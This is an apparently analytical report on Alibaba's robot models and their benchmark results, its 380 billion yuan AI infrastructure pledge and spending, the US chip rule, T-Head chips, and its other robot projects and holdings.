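Few buyers would want a robot to do all 30 tasks, so the average matters less to a factory than the score on the job it needs done. Even ten out of ten at placing cups on coasters would be limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails one time in ten still has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. On a production line that repeated the job 1,000 times a day, that robot would fail about 100 times, and someone would have to be there to deal with the failures.

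A home is harder because household chores have to be done in sequence. If clearing up after dinner took three tasks, each with a 45% chance of success, the robot would complete all three about 9% of the time. A household also can't supply hundreds of demonstrations or return the bowls to approved positions before each attempt.

A contest in Shanghai in November 2026 suggests how much work it takes to adapt a robot model to new tasks. Ant Lingbo, the robotics company of the payments group Ant, gave 15 teams 48 hours to get its LingBot-VLA 2.0 model working on three tasks with the same kind of two-armed robot that RoboChallenge uses. *榜单之外* (Zhidx 智东西, 2026) reports that when one team trained the model on the organisers' 647 demonstrations alone, it succeeded about 10% of the time. The team spent the contest adding more than 700 recordings aimed at the model's failures. LingBot-VLA 2.0 is not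 Alibaba's model, but a customer adapting RobotManip should probably expect similar work.

### How far to trust the score

Dexmal makes robot models as well as testing them. Qi Chengyong's (齐铖湧) *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* (2026) reports that the company took first place on RoboDojo, a rival benchmark, in August 2026. Alibaba was reportedly the sole investor in Dexmal's A+ funding round in late 2025. Dexmal therefore has conflicting interests, since its models compete with Alibaba's but Alibaba is a shareholder. The stake is not evidence that anyone adjusted a score, and testers have less room to help a favoured model because they match each starting scene to a picture. But the stake does make RoboChallenge less independent of Alibaba than an outside test should be.

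Another weakness is that RoboChallenge never receives the models. Each entrant runs its model on its own computers, which take in the robot's camera images and send back movements. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check which model is running. An entrant could use a separately tuned model for each task, or even have a person steer the robot. They rely on entrants' honesty and encourage them to publish their models so that others can repeat the results. There is no evidence that Alibaba cheated, and its eight scores of zero make cheating less likely. RoboChallenge's testers watched the robot succeed and fail, but they have only the Qwen team's word that a generalist model produced those results.

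### The case against standard benchmarks

The Qwen team also tested RobotManip in simulation, where it beat π0.5 on every benchmark the two shared. The table gives success rates in percent for the better version of each model. The team reported results for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on only two of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | RobotManip | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 99.2 | 97.6 | – |
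| RoboTwin, hard | 94.0 | 76.8 | – |
| LIBERO-Plus | 91.4 | 84.4 | – |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, hard | 69.4 | 47.9 | 20.7 |
| EBench | 45.6 | 27.1 | – |
| RoboCasa365 | 35.9 | 16.9 | – |
| RoboTwin-IF (following instructions) | 72.2 | 49.6 | 16.6 |
| RoboTwin-XE (unfamiliar robots) | 23.9 | 9.2 | – |

The team argues that almost nothing about pretraining can be learned from the first two rows. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a wide range of robot data before anyone tunes it for a particular job. In LIBERO and RoboTwin, the training examples and the test come from the same scenes and tasks, so a model can do well by memorising patterns. To show this, the team built a version of RobotManip that skipped the 38,100 hours of pretraining. It scored 98.2% on LIBERO, slightly above the fully pretrained π0.5.

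In RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, a simulated test, models train only on tidy scenes and then face altered and cluttered ones. The version without pretraining fell from 71.6% in tidy scenes to 22.6% in the altered and cluttered ones, while the matching pretrained version fell only from 73.2% to 62.6%.

This is a convincing experiment, and later work supports its conclusion about the older tests. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combined results from four simulated benchmarks and found that the best models had outgrown both LIBERO and RoboTwin. However, the Qwen team designed two of its preferred tests, RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE, and was a little generous in reporting the second. It advertises a 3.2-fold lead over π0.5 on unfamiliar robots, but that figure is based on the weaker of π0.5's two control methods. The lead over the stronger one is 2.6-fold.

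By the Qwen team's own reasoning, careful tuning could account for a good part of Alibaba's headline result on RoboChallenge. Table30 supplies demonstrations of the same tasks it tests, recorded on the same types of robot, and its testers copy the starting positions from recordings in the same collection. Lighting and cameras drift a little, but the setup is much closer to LIBERO than to Clean2Rand. An entry from the version without pretraining would help settle how much tuning contributed, but the team's RoboChallenge results don't include one.

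The team also controlled RoboChallenge's robots through their joint angles and did not use its camera-based representation of gripper movements, which it credits with transferring skills between robots. First place is therefore little direct evidence for that part of the design.

### Results in Alibaba's own laboratory

RobotManip did far better on the Qwen team's own robots. After training on 22.9 hours of demonstrations with an ALOHA robot, it completed 31 of 35 attempts at familiar tasks, while π0.5 completed 15. With clutter, unfamiliar objects or a flashing disco light, it completed 35 of 40, and π0.5 again completed 15. In all five attempts at a drawer task, it opened the drawer, put a block inside and closed it, although it had failed all ten attempts with RoboChallenge's drawer.

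The two drawer results can both be right, because the robots and drawers were different. But the Qwen team chose these tasks and ran the tests itself, and Yakefu and colleagues saw results drift upwards under those conditions. The 45% is the better guide to how RobotManip performs when others use it.

Another of the team's tests may be more useful to a customer. The team argues that an engineer adopting a model usually has only "a handful of demonstrations", so it tested this case on a two-armed ARX robot, with 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and 50 for a fifth. RobotManip completed 12 of 50 attempts, twice as many as π0.5, and neither model ever inserted a screw. That is a solid lead for RobotManip, but a 24% success rate is still far from what a working product would need.

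### The field by late 2026

RobotManip's 45% was near the top of Table30 only briefly. Zhidx reported on 16 November 2026 that the leader had changed several times in the benchmark's first year and that the best success rate had risen from just over 40% to nearly 70%. Zhidx didn't name the leader or specify the track. The starting figure is close to the 42.67% that π0.5 scored when tuned task by task, so the figure of nearly 70% may also come from models tuned that way, in which case Alibaba could still lead among generalists.

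Other Chinese companies overtook RobotManip on some tests within weeks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a July paper on a model trained with more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, reports 57.4% on RoboCasa365, where RobotManip scored 35.9%. That was 10.8 points above the previous best, so at least one other model had already passed Alibaba's. There are also enough leaderboards that several companies can each rank first on one. In June, for example, the start-up Spirit AI said its model was the first from China to top RoboArena (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*).

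RobotManip has held up better on RoboTwin. *CogACT2* (November 2026) lists it at 93.9% on the ordinary version, close to ABot-M0.5 at 94.1% and LingBot-VA 2.0 at 93.6%. When trained only on tidy scenes, which the Qwen team considers the fairer test, RobotManip averaged 77.1% and the newer GigaBrain-0.7-Base 67.4%.

Researchers have moved on to harder tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July with a simulated part and a real one. In the real part, robots attempt each of 18 tasks ten times. π0.5 succeeded in only 17.06% of these attempts, according to *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). On the simulated part, Yang and colleagues found that the best score by a robot-trained model doubled from 21% to 42% in four months. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a model from the Chinese company X Square Robot, achieved the 42% score and also ranked first among the 44 models they compared across all four benchmarks.

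The strongest foreign competition may now come from models without robot training. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model that controls the robot through a fixed software layer, ranked sixth of the 44. Anthropic reported 65% on RoboDojo for Claude Fable 5.2, well above WALL-OSS-1.0-lite's score. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra scored 57.1% on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 42.9% for the best robot-trained model it lists.

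These results come from simulation. Yang and colleagues found that the general models did worse than their overall level would predict on precise work and long sequences of steps, but better on open-ended tasks. For now, that leaves specialised models like RobotManip an advantage in jobs such as plugging in a cable, where a gripper has to be in exactly the right place. That position is less secure than Alibaba's launch suggested, because general models are also improving quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked 39th, and GPT-6-Astra ranked sixth five months later with the same control software.

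## The 380 billion yuan pledge and what has been spent

Well before it released a robot model, Alibaba committed to paying for the enormous amount of computing that general-purpose models need. On 24 February 2025 it pledged to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, in cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years. It said this was more than it had spent on AI and cloud in the previous decade. Caixin's *Alibaba's $53 Billion Bet on an AI and Cloud Expansion Windfall* (2025) states that the pledge exceeds Alibaba's total capital expenditure over ten years. Alibaba's own claim is narrower and safer to use, since capital expenditure covers all lasting assets, including warehouses and offices as well as servers.

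On an earnings call shortly before, chief executive Eddie Wu had called AI a "once-in-a-generation" opportunity and said that Alibaba's main long-term aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He argued that AI that could replicate both physical and intellectual labour might reshape industries around the world. As models improved, cloud networks would process and distribute a growing share of the data they generated, and Alibaba Cloud would sell the computing.

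Wu's remark about physical labour is the pledge's clearest link to robots, but the link is loose because he was describing how big the market for AI could become. His more immediate argument was that cloud computing was Alibaba's clearest source of revenue from AI. Even that depended partly on future growth, because Alibaba Cloud's revenue from customers outside the group was growing by only 11% a year at the time.

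In its notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Alibaba described the pledge as a plan and attached the usual warning about forward-looking statements. It gave a total, a period and a purpose, but no yearly budget or list of which spending would count toward the total.

### Six quarters of spending

The best guide to progress is the capital expenditure in Alibaba's quarterly results, such as *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). For the two September quarters, the capital expenditure figures below come from Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) and the cash flow figures from Ifeng's (凤凰网) *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company has left from running its business after capital expenditure. All figures are in billions of yuan.

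| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 11.3 |
| March 2026 | 26.9 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | 244.2 | −125.8 |

Alibaba therefore spent 244.2 billion yuan in six full quarters, or 64% of the pledge in about half the time. The table leaves out the quarter in which Alibaba made the pledge, because most of that quarter had already passed. Judging from its reported cash flows, Alibaba spent about 24 billion yuan on capital expenditure that quarter.

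Spending fell for three quarters in a row and then more than doubled. Alibaba gave several reasons for the jump in June 2026, including the timing of purchases and an expected increase in customers' use of AI agents, which need ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as specialised AI chips. It also paid higher prices for many chip components, so part of the increase bought no extra computing. It gave much the same reasons in September, when spending was 60% higher than a year earlier, and added that it was expanding its computing capacity faster.

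### What counts towards the pledge

Group capital expenditure includes some spending that doesn't count towards the pledge, because it covers everything Alibaba builds or buys for long-term use, including assets for its shopping and delivery businesses. In November 2025 Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, said Alibaba had put about 120 billion yuan of capital expenditure into AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters. The group's total for those quarters was roughly 126 billion, but half of that period has to be estimated from cash flows, and the estimate could be off by several billion. On those numbers, about 95% of group capital expenditure went to AI and cloud. If the same share held for the six quarters in the table, about 232 billion yuan would count towards the pledge.

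Capital expenditure could also understate Alibaba's spending towards the pledge. Alibaba rents some of its data-centre space from other companies, and it mentioned rising "co-location fees" for such space in its December 2025 results. This rent pays for cloud infrastructure, but it is a running cost, so it isn't included in capital expenditure. Alibaba's announcement of the pledge doesn't make clear whether rent counts towards it.

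These differences could move the total by some billions of yuan, but Alibaba is ahead of schedule either way.

### Will Alibaba go past 380 billion?

Alibaba's managers began talking about a larger sum within the first year. In August 2025 they repeated the original figure, alongside another 50 billion yuan for their consumer businesses, according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* records that by November 2025 they were telling investors AI spending might exceed 380 billion yuan, depending on supply and demand. They did not make a new pledge. Rao Fuying (饶富英, 2026) still used the original figure in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

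Alibaba will very probably still exceed the pledge. About 136 billion yuan remained to be spent at the end of September 2026, with nearly 17 months to go. To spend exactly 380 billion, Alibaba would have to cut its capital expenditure to about 24 billion yuan a quarter, less than in any quarter in the table. Wu said in November 2026 that investment would instead be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Even at the average pace of the past six quarters, the total would pass 380 billion around the end of July 2027, about seven months early.

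Alibaba's pledge to spend at least 380 billion yuan sounded huge in February 2025, but rising demand and chip prices have since made it fairly easy to meet.

### No separate money for robots

Alibaba has not publicly assigned any of the pledge to robots. It launched Qwen-Robot two weeks before the end of the June 2026 quarter, but the new models it described in that quarter's results were for language, coding, video, audio, image and music, not robots. It did mention embodied AI in the September results, as one of several industries whose companies were buying more cloud services.

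The robot models may still benefit from the pledge, since Alibaba can use the same data-centre servers to train them and to answer shoppers' questions. It could therefore spend a good deal on robots without listing them separately in its budget.

The robot models seem to have cost very little so far. Training the larger Qwen-RobotNav took 2,816 chip-hours, which would cost about 140,000 yuan at 50 yuan an hour, a generous guess at the rental price of a chip. That is less than a millionth of the pledge. Staff, data and any failed training runs would add to the total, and the much bigger Qwen-RobotWorld surely cost more, but even a project a thousand times as expensive would use only about 0.04% of the 380 billion yuan.

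The size of the pledge is very weak evidence that Alibaba is investing heavily in robots, because the company would probably need nearly all of those data centres even if it had never released a robot model.

### Where model research appears in the accounts

Capital expenditure excludes the salaries of the people who built Qwen-Robot. Alibaba records pay for researchers and engineers mainly under product development expenses, which were 22.5 billion yuan in the June 2026 quarter, up from 15.0 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the rise to research staff and the cost of technology infrastructure. The total covers the whole group, including people who work on shopping apps, so it overstates Alibaba's spending on AI research.

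Spending on data centres and chips reduces profits more slowly. If Alibaba pays 500,000 yuan for a server that it expects to last five years, the full amount counts as capital expenditure in the quarter when it pays. The cost then reduces profits by 25,000 yuan a quarter for twenty quarters. Because of this gradual charge, called depreciation, a company can spend very heavily for a year or two before its profits show the full effect.

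Alibaba measures the profit of each part of its business by "adjusted EBITA", which is profit after depreciation but before interest, tax, and items such as pay in shares and write-downs of past acquisitions.

Until March 2026, Alibaba included its model laboratories in a segment called "All others", together with supermarkets, maps and entertainment. That segment lost 21.2 billion yuan in the March quarter, but much of the money went to attracting users to the Qwen app, so the loss is a poor measure of research spending. Since the June quarter, Alibaba has grouped the laboratories with the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices, under "AI Labs and Applications".

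The table gives adjusted EBITA, in billions of yuan, for this segment and for the cloud segment, which now includes T-Head. The cloud figure for September 2025 is calculated from Alibaba's reported growth rate.

| Segment | June 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications | −3.2 | −3.4 | −13.9 | −10.5 |

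Qwen-Robot's research costs presumably fall under the AI Labs and Applications segment, although Alibaba gives no figure for them. Alibaba attributes the segment's losses partly to work on AI capabilities and partly to the cost of running the Qwen app, which rises with use. Some of Alibaba's other robot research falls outside the segment, since Amap, the mapping business behind the ABot models, is still in "All others".

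Any measure of Alibaba's return on AI should include both the cloud segment's profit and the laboratories' loss. Alibaba Cloud sells computing to other parts of Alibaba as well as to outsiders. Of its 61 billion yuan of revenue in the September 2026 quarter, about 47 billion came from outside, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*. The laboratories are presumably among the internal customers, in which case some of the cloud's profit comes from their spending. Together, the two segments lost 1.7 billion yuan that quarter, down from 8.2 billion in the previous one and much less than the laboratories lost on their own.

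### Finding the cash

Over the six quarters in the table, Alibaba's operations brought in about 115 billion yuan in cash, less than half of its capital expenditure. As recently as the fiscal year to March 2025, which ended just after the pledge, the company had positive free cash flow of 73.9 billion yuan.

Besides AI, Alibaba was spending heavily on what it calls quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries soon after people order them. In December 2025 it blamed quick commerce for most of the fall in free cash flow. By June 2026 it attributed the decline mainly to cloud infrastructure, and in September quick-commerce losses were shrinking while free cash flow remained deeply negative.

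To help pay for this spending, Alibaba has drawn on its cash and raised money from investors and banks. Its cash and similar investments fell from 597 billion yuan in March 2025 to 475 billion in June 2026. In 2025 it raised about 32 billion yuan, after costs, from bonds that holders can exchange for shares, and in the June 2026 quarter it borrowed a net 11 billion from banks.

In August 2026, Alibaba sold new shares worth about 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, or roughly 69 billion yuan. Rao reports that the company promised to spend all of the proceeds on AI, mainly on infrastructure. The proceeds would cover only a little more than three months of capital expenditure at the June rate. The sale also reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company. Ifeng calculates that the average number of shares in the September quarter was about 3.1% higher than a year earlier.

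Alibaba still has large reserves, with 488 billion yuan in cash and similar investments at the end of September 2026. After subtracting its debts, AlphaSense puts the figure at 32.9 billion dollars, or about 220 billion yuan. If Alibaba continued to lose cash at the September rate, that would last until about the spring of 2028. This is a little tight, because Wu doesn't expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of that year and expects spending to rise in the meantime. But much of the debt isn't due for more than five years, and excluding it raises the net figure to 49 billion dollars. Alibaba could also borrow more or slow its spending.

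### The US chip rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba published its September results, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that may force Alibaba to slow down. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. Ifeng reports that under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to obtain high-end AI chips if they might supply computing to companies in China or other restricted countries. Data centres that already supply these companies have 90 days to get a licence.

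The rule could affect Alibaba as both a buyer and a seller of computing. The company can no longer count on renting the best American chips abroad to make up for those it cannot buy in China. Alibaba Cloud would also presumably need licences to put advanced American chips in any of its data centres outside China that serve Chinese customers.

Wu told investors that cloud revenue might grow by 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, which begins in April 2027, compared with 53% in the September quarter. He expects growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, as Chinese-made computing becomes easier to get. He also warned that Alibaba might lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, and its investment plan with it. Companies measure data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity limits how many chips they can run. Twenty gigawatts is about the output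 of 20 large nuclear reactors.

Wu said that customers still wanted more computing than the market could supply, so falling demand doesn't seem to be the reason for the warning. A lower goal would mean that Alibaba couldn't get enough chips to meet the demand it sees. That would be a serious problem, though a better one than having empty data centres. The warning concerns what Alibaba builds over a longer period and doesn't threaten the 380 billion yuan pledge, which runs until February 2028 and which Alibaba is likely to exceed before then.

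Alibaba has kept its target of 100 billion dollars in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. At the September 2026 rate, that revenue would be about 28 billion dollars a year. Reaching the target would take average growth of just under 40% a year, so the target is still possible under Wu's lower forecast for the next fiscal year. But if growth were at the bottom of his range, it would have to recover strongly afterwards.

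### T-Head's chips

Alibaba is responding to the American restrictions mainly with AI chips from T-Head. By the time of its March 2026 results, Alibaba had installed more than 100,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips in its public cloud, and over 30 carmakers and self-driving companies were using them for research. By the June results, more than 650 outside customers were using the chips through Alibaba Cloud.

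The newest Zhenwu chip in wide use is the M890. In August 2026 Alibaba began offering it in "supernodes", groups of chips connected so closely that they can work together on one very large model. Rao reports that the supernodes can run models with more than two trillion parameters, which is important for Alibaba because its flagship Qwen models are about that size.

T-Head presented its next chip, the V900, in September 2026. AlphaSense reports that it has three times the computing performance of the M890, with mass production planned for the first quarter of 2027 and large-scale use in supernodes from the second. Another chip, the J900, is due to go into production in 2028. Alibaba's performance figures for the V900 deserve some caution because the chip has not yet reached customers.

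By November 2026, the Qwen team was training its next model on T-Head chips, according to Alibaba's managers. This is encouraging for T-Head because training, which may keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, is usually harder to move to a new type of chip than running a finished model. If the training goes well, Alibaba will depend much less on American chips for its most demanding work.

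T-Head's chips could also help Alibaba's finances. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying another designer's profit margin, and Nvidia's is large. In August 2026, Alibaba's managers argued that most of the value in AI lay in chips and cloud infrastructure for the time being, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. T-Head has also filed confidentially to list its shares, which could bring in outside money.

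The plan's main weakness is that the US rule takes effect now, while T-Head's new chips should arrive in quantity only in 2027 and 2028. T-Head designs the chips but relies on a supply chain to produce them, so a good design does not guarantee enough chips. Wu's forecasts of faster cloud growth and positive cash flow in 2028 depend on the chip supply increasing on time.

### The argument among investors

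Revenue is the best evidence in favour of the spending. Sales of Alibaba's AI-related products doubled in six months, from 9.0 billion yuan in the March 2026 quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter, though the reorganisation that brought in T-Head may have helped a little. In May 2026 Jacob Cooke, who runs a consultancy in Beijing, said AI-related growth should accelerate further (ABC News, *China's Alibaba reports 38% jump in AI and cloud revenue*). He was right, as annual growth in cloud revenue from outside customers rose from 40% at the time to 64% in the September quarter.

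The cloud business has also become more profitable as it has grown. Its adjusted EBITA margin rose from about 7% in the June 2025 quarter to 14.5% in September 2026. Wu has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and that he considers this fairly certain. The segment results can't confirm this, because they combine new AI servers with older equipment and ordinary cloud services. But margins would be unlikely to rise if the business were buying far more computing than it could sell.

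Some analysts find this convincing. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, raised its target for Alibaba's American shares from 200 to 205 dollars on the day of the September results, according to Ifeng. It expects the US rule to delay cloud growth without weakening the case for owning the shares, and thinks a shortage of computing power may let Alibaba charge more. A year earlier, after the September 2025 results, Morningstar also judged the shares undervalued. It cut its profit forecasts for the next few years by 5% to 7% but left its longer-term estimates largely unchanged.

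Investors have been far less enthusiastic. Alibaba's American shares closed at 83.31 dollars after the September 2026 results, well under half of Mizuho's target and down about 43% since the start of the year. The spending probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Chinese technology shares in general were doing badly. The next morning in Hong Kong, Alibaba's shares rose about 2% while the index of technology companies fell nearly 4%.

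Sceptics can point to the weakness of the business that pays for much of this spending. Customer management revenue, the advertising fees and commissions that merchants pay on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites, fell by 5% in the September quarter. It would have grown by only 1% without a change in how Alibaba accounts for subsidies. The group's net profit of 64.4 billion yuan included 73.3 billion of interest and investment income, mostly from increases in the value of shares that Alibaba owns. Without such gains and some other items, profit was 19.9 billion, about a quarter below what analysts had expected.

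Depreciation is probably the strongest reason for doubt. In the June 2026 quarter, Alibaba recorded about 11.8 billion yuan of depreciation against 67.7 billion of capital expenditure, so most of the cost of its new equipment had not yet been deducted from profits. If everything it bought that quarter lasts five years, those purchases alone will add about 3.4 billion yuan to costs every quarter until 2031. The cloud segment earned only 8.8 billion in its best quarter so far. Revenue has grown fast enough to absorb these charges until now, but it will have to keep doing so in a year when Wu expects growth to slow and spending to rise. Mizuho's prediction of a mere delay therefore depends heavily on T-Head delivering its chips on time.

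## Alibaba's other robot projects, its stakes in robot companies and its cloud sales

Alibaba reports no figure for robots in its accounts, so its laboratories, shareholdings and customers are better evidence of how important robots are to the company. Qwen-Robot is one of several Alibaba robot projects, and Alibaba also owns small stakes in rival robot companies.

### From a small team to the June release

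Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then Qwen's technology lead, announced on 8 October 2025 that he had set up a "small team for robotics and embodied AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). He wrote that models that handle several kinds of input were learning to act as agents, using tools and memory on long tasks. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025) quotes him as adding that they "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world." RobotNav, which a planning model calls as a tool, is close to what he described.

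Lin resigned in early March 2026, before the launch, and other prominent members of the team left within a day, according to *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison thought the trigger might be a reorganisation that put a researcher hired from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but he had not confirmed this. Alibaba also moved Qwen into its new Token Hub group in March.

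The robot work continued after this. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, published three months later, still lists Lin as a core contributor. People who start a project ordinarily get such credit, so the listing doesn't show that he helped finish it. RobotManip is built on a Qwen3.5 model, and Alibaba released that family only in the weeks before he left, so much of the final training probably happened without him.

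The project went from a small team to three models in eight months. That was fast, partly because the team started from existing Qwen models and collected no robot recordings of its own.

### DAMO Academy's RynnBrain

DAMO Academy, Alibaba's other research arm, released robot models before the Qwen suite existed. *RynnBrain* (2026), published in February, describes a family of models for understanding physical scenes, with four specialised versions, including one for navigation, one for planning and one for controlling a robot's movements. DAMO released the family under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use the models commercially without paying.

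DAMO builds on Qwen's models. The largest model in DAMO's first release was based on Qwen3-VL, according to *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark paper that tested it. Version 1.1, dated 31 July 2026, is based on Qwen3.5 and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 122 billion parameters.

What DAMO adds is a long course of training on physical questions before the model ever learns to move a robot. In version 1.1 this includes predicting where to take hold of something. The model outputs

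$$a = (p, \theta), \qquad p = (x, y)$$

where $p$ is the centre of the grasp in the picture and $\theta$ is the angle of the line between the gripper's two fingers. Asked to pick up a mug, it marks the handle. The earlier version drew a rectangle around the grasp, but the right size for the rectangle depended on the gripper, so two equally good grasps could get very different marks in training. DAMO made 2.6 million examples in the new format. It also trained the two smaller models to output a box in three dimensions around an object, with its position and size in metres.

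To test whether this helps a real robot, DAMO trained plain Qwen3.5 and RynnBrain into control models, using the same demonstrations, method and settings for both. It tested the two control models on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each, and compared them with models from Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. *RynnBrain 1.1* reports percentages, which convert to these numbers of successes.

| Control model | Sprinkling petals | Pouring wine | Picking up spatulas | Total of 60 |
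|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from plain Qwen3.5 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 |
| Started from RynnBrain, one model per job | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 |
| Started from RynnBrain, one model for all | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 |

The gap between 36 and 52 is too large to be luck, and DAMO kept everything else the same, so the different starting model is the likely cause. The lead over GR00T is less certain, and the all-in-one model's three extra successes could easily be chance. DAMO also chose the jobs and ran the trials itself.

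DAMO didn't test Qwen-RobotManip, so the result doesn't show one Alibaba laboratory beating another's robot model. DAMO built its own "Qwen-based" model for the comparison, without the 38,100 hours of movement data that the Qwen team used. The result does suggest that plain Qwen3.5, which RobotManip is built on, is not the best starting point. The Qwen team could try combining DAMO's training with its own movement data.

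DAMO's comparison on MMSI, a test of reasoning across several pictures, is harder to believe. Plain Qwen3.5's score fell from 28.3 to 9.2 as the model grew from 2 billion to 122 billion parameters, while RynnBrain's rose from 40.5 to 52.0. DAMO concludes that larger models don't learn this kind of reasoning without training on physical scenes. But each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25. The largest Qwen3.5 model may have scored 9.2 because the marking software didn't accept the format of its answers.

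### Amap's robot dog

Amap, Alibaba's mapping business, has come closer to a product. By January 2026 it had set up an embodied-intelligence division and begun work on a world model, according to a Sina Tech report cited in *Alibaba's Amap Advances World Model Development, Eyes New Product Applications* (Zhang and Xing, 2026). In April, TechNode's *Alibaba's Amap to launch first embodied robot starting with robotic dog* (2026) described Amap's forthcoming four-legged robot as reportedly the group's first embodied robot product. Insiders said the division was also exploring humanoids.

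The robot, Tutu, is a guide dog that led visually impaired people through the crowd at the finish line of a humanoid-robot half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April. Alibaba's *Amap Demonstrates the Future of Physical AI with Robotic Guide Showcase* (2026) says it was built because China has more than 17 million visually impaired people and about 400 working guide dogs. Alibaba describes Tutu as the first fully autonomous robot guide dog for complex open environments, but doesn't report how often it makes mistakes.

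Amap has live traffic data, which the Qwen team lacks. Tutu uses this data to account for road conditions up to three kilometres away, far beyond camera range.

Amap's ABot models cover the same areas as Qwen-Robot. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report from February, describes a navigation model for five kinds of task: going to a point, searching for an object, following directions, following a person, and finding a named place such as a shop. RobotNav also handles the first four. ABot-M0 controls arms and grippers, and ABot-World is a world model. Amap released ABot-M0 openly, along with its training data and methods.

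In July, Amap announced four more models and a software framework for running robot agents in *Alibaba's Amap Unveils Full-Stack ABot Upgrade for Embodied AI Robots* (PR Newswire, 2026). The new navigation model, ABot-N1, has a slow module that reasons about the route and a fast one that steers, and Amap reports that it has a 92.9% success rate outdoors. Amap says ABot-M0.5 handles tasks that combine walking and gripping, such as going to a water dispenser and filling a cup.

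ABot-M0.5 also differs from the Qwen design by combining prediction and control in a single model, while the Qwen team keeps them apart in RobotWorld and RobotManip. Amap combines them because, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABot-M0.5*, VLAs mostly react to what they see and have no explicit model of what will happen next. Predicted images are never quite right, so Amap trains the model to produce sensible movements even from flawed ones. Amap says ABot-M0.5 beat the previous best result on RoboCasa365, the simulated benchmark on which RobotManip scored 35.9%.

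### Ant's models

Ant Lingbo, Ant Group's robotics company, uses the name Robbyant in English. Alibaba owns 32.65% of Ant but doesn't control it, so Ant's robot work shouldn't count as Alibaba's, though the companies are closely linked and do much the same work in robotics. In January 2026, Ant announced LingBot-VLA through Business Wire, calling it its first open-source embodied-AI model. Version 2.0 followed on 8 July, and Ant promised support for more kinds of robot in *Robbyant Upgrades and Open-Sources LingBot-VLA 2.0* (2026).

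Robbyant also makes LingBot-VA 2.0, which repeatedly predicts what the robot will see, chooses a movement and checks the prediction against what the camera shows, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robbyant launches LingBot-VA 2.0 embodied-native world-action model*. Ant, like Amap, has therefore put prediction inside the control model. The Qwen team keeps the two separate, which may still prove to be the right choice.

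### Parallel efforts

Alibaba is running parallel efforts. The Qwen team, DAMO and Amap each have a navigation model and a model for handling objects. Some of the engineering is also similar. RobotManip represents any robot's movements in 80 slots and masks the unused ones, and RynnBrain's control model, published six weeks later, does the same with 81. Both draw on earlier research, so neither team necessarily copied the other, but they solved the same problem separately. In its results tables, the Qwen team treats ABot-N0, another Alibaba model, as a competitor, as it does models from outside the company.

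Three attempts at a robot model may be better than one, because nobody yet knows which design will work and training these models costs little by Alibaba's standards. Because DAMO relies on Qwen, improvements in the general models also reach at least two of the three teams. But the duplication makes it harder to see the June launch as the centre of a single plan for robots. A company that wants an Alibaba model for its robot arm has at least three to choose from, and Alibaba hasn't explained which one to pick.

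### Alibaba's shares in robot companies

Unitree, whose robot dog searched for the suitcase, is the best-documented of Alibaba's holdings. Unitree's prospectus, dated 25 May 2026, shows that the Alibaba subsidiary Hangzhou Haoyue paid about 60 million yuan for new shares in June 2025. The shares amounted to 0.449% of the company, or 0.404% after the stock-market listing. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter averaged more than 60 million yuan every three hours.

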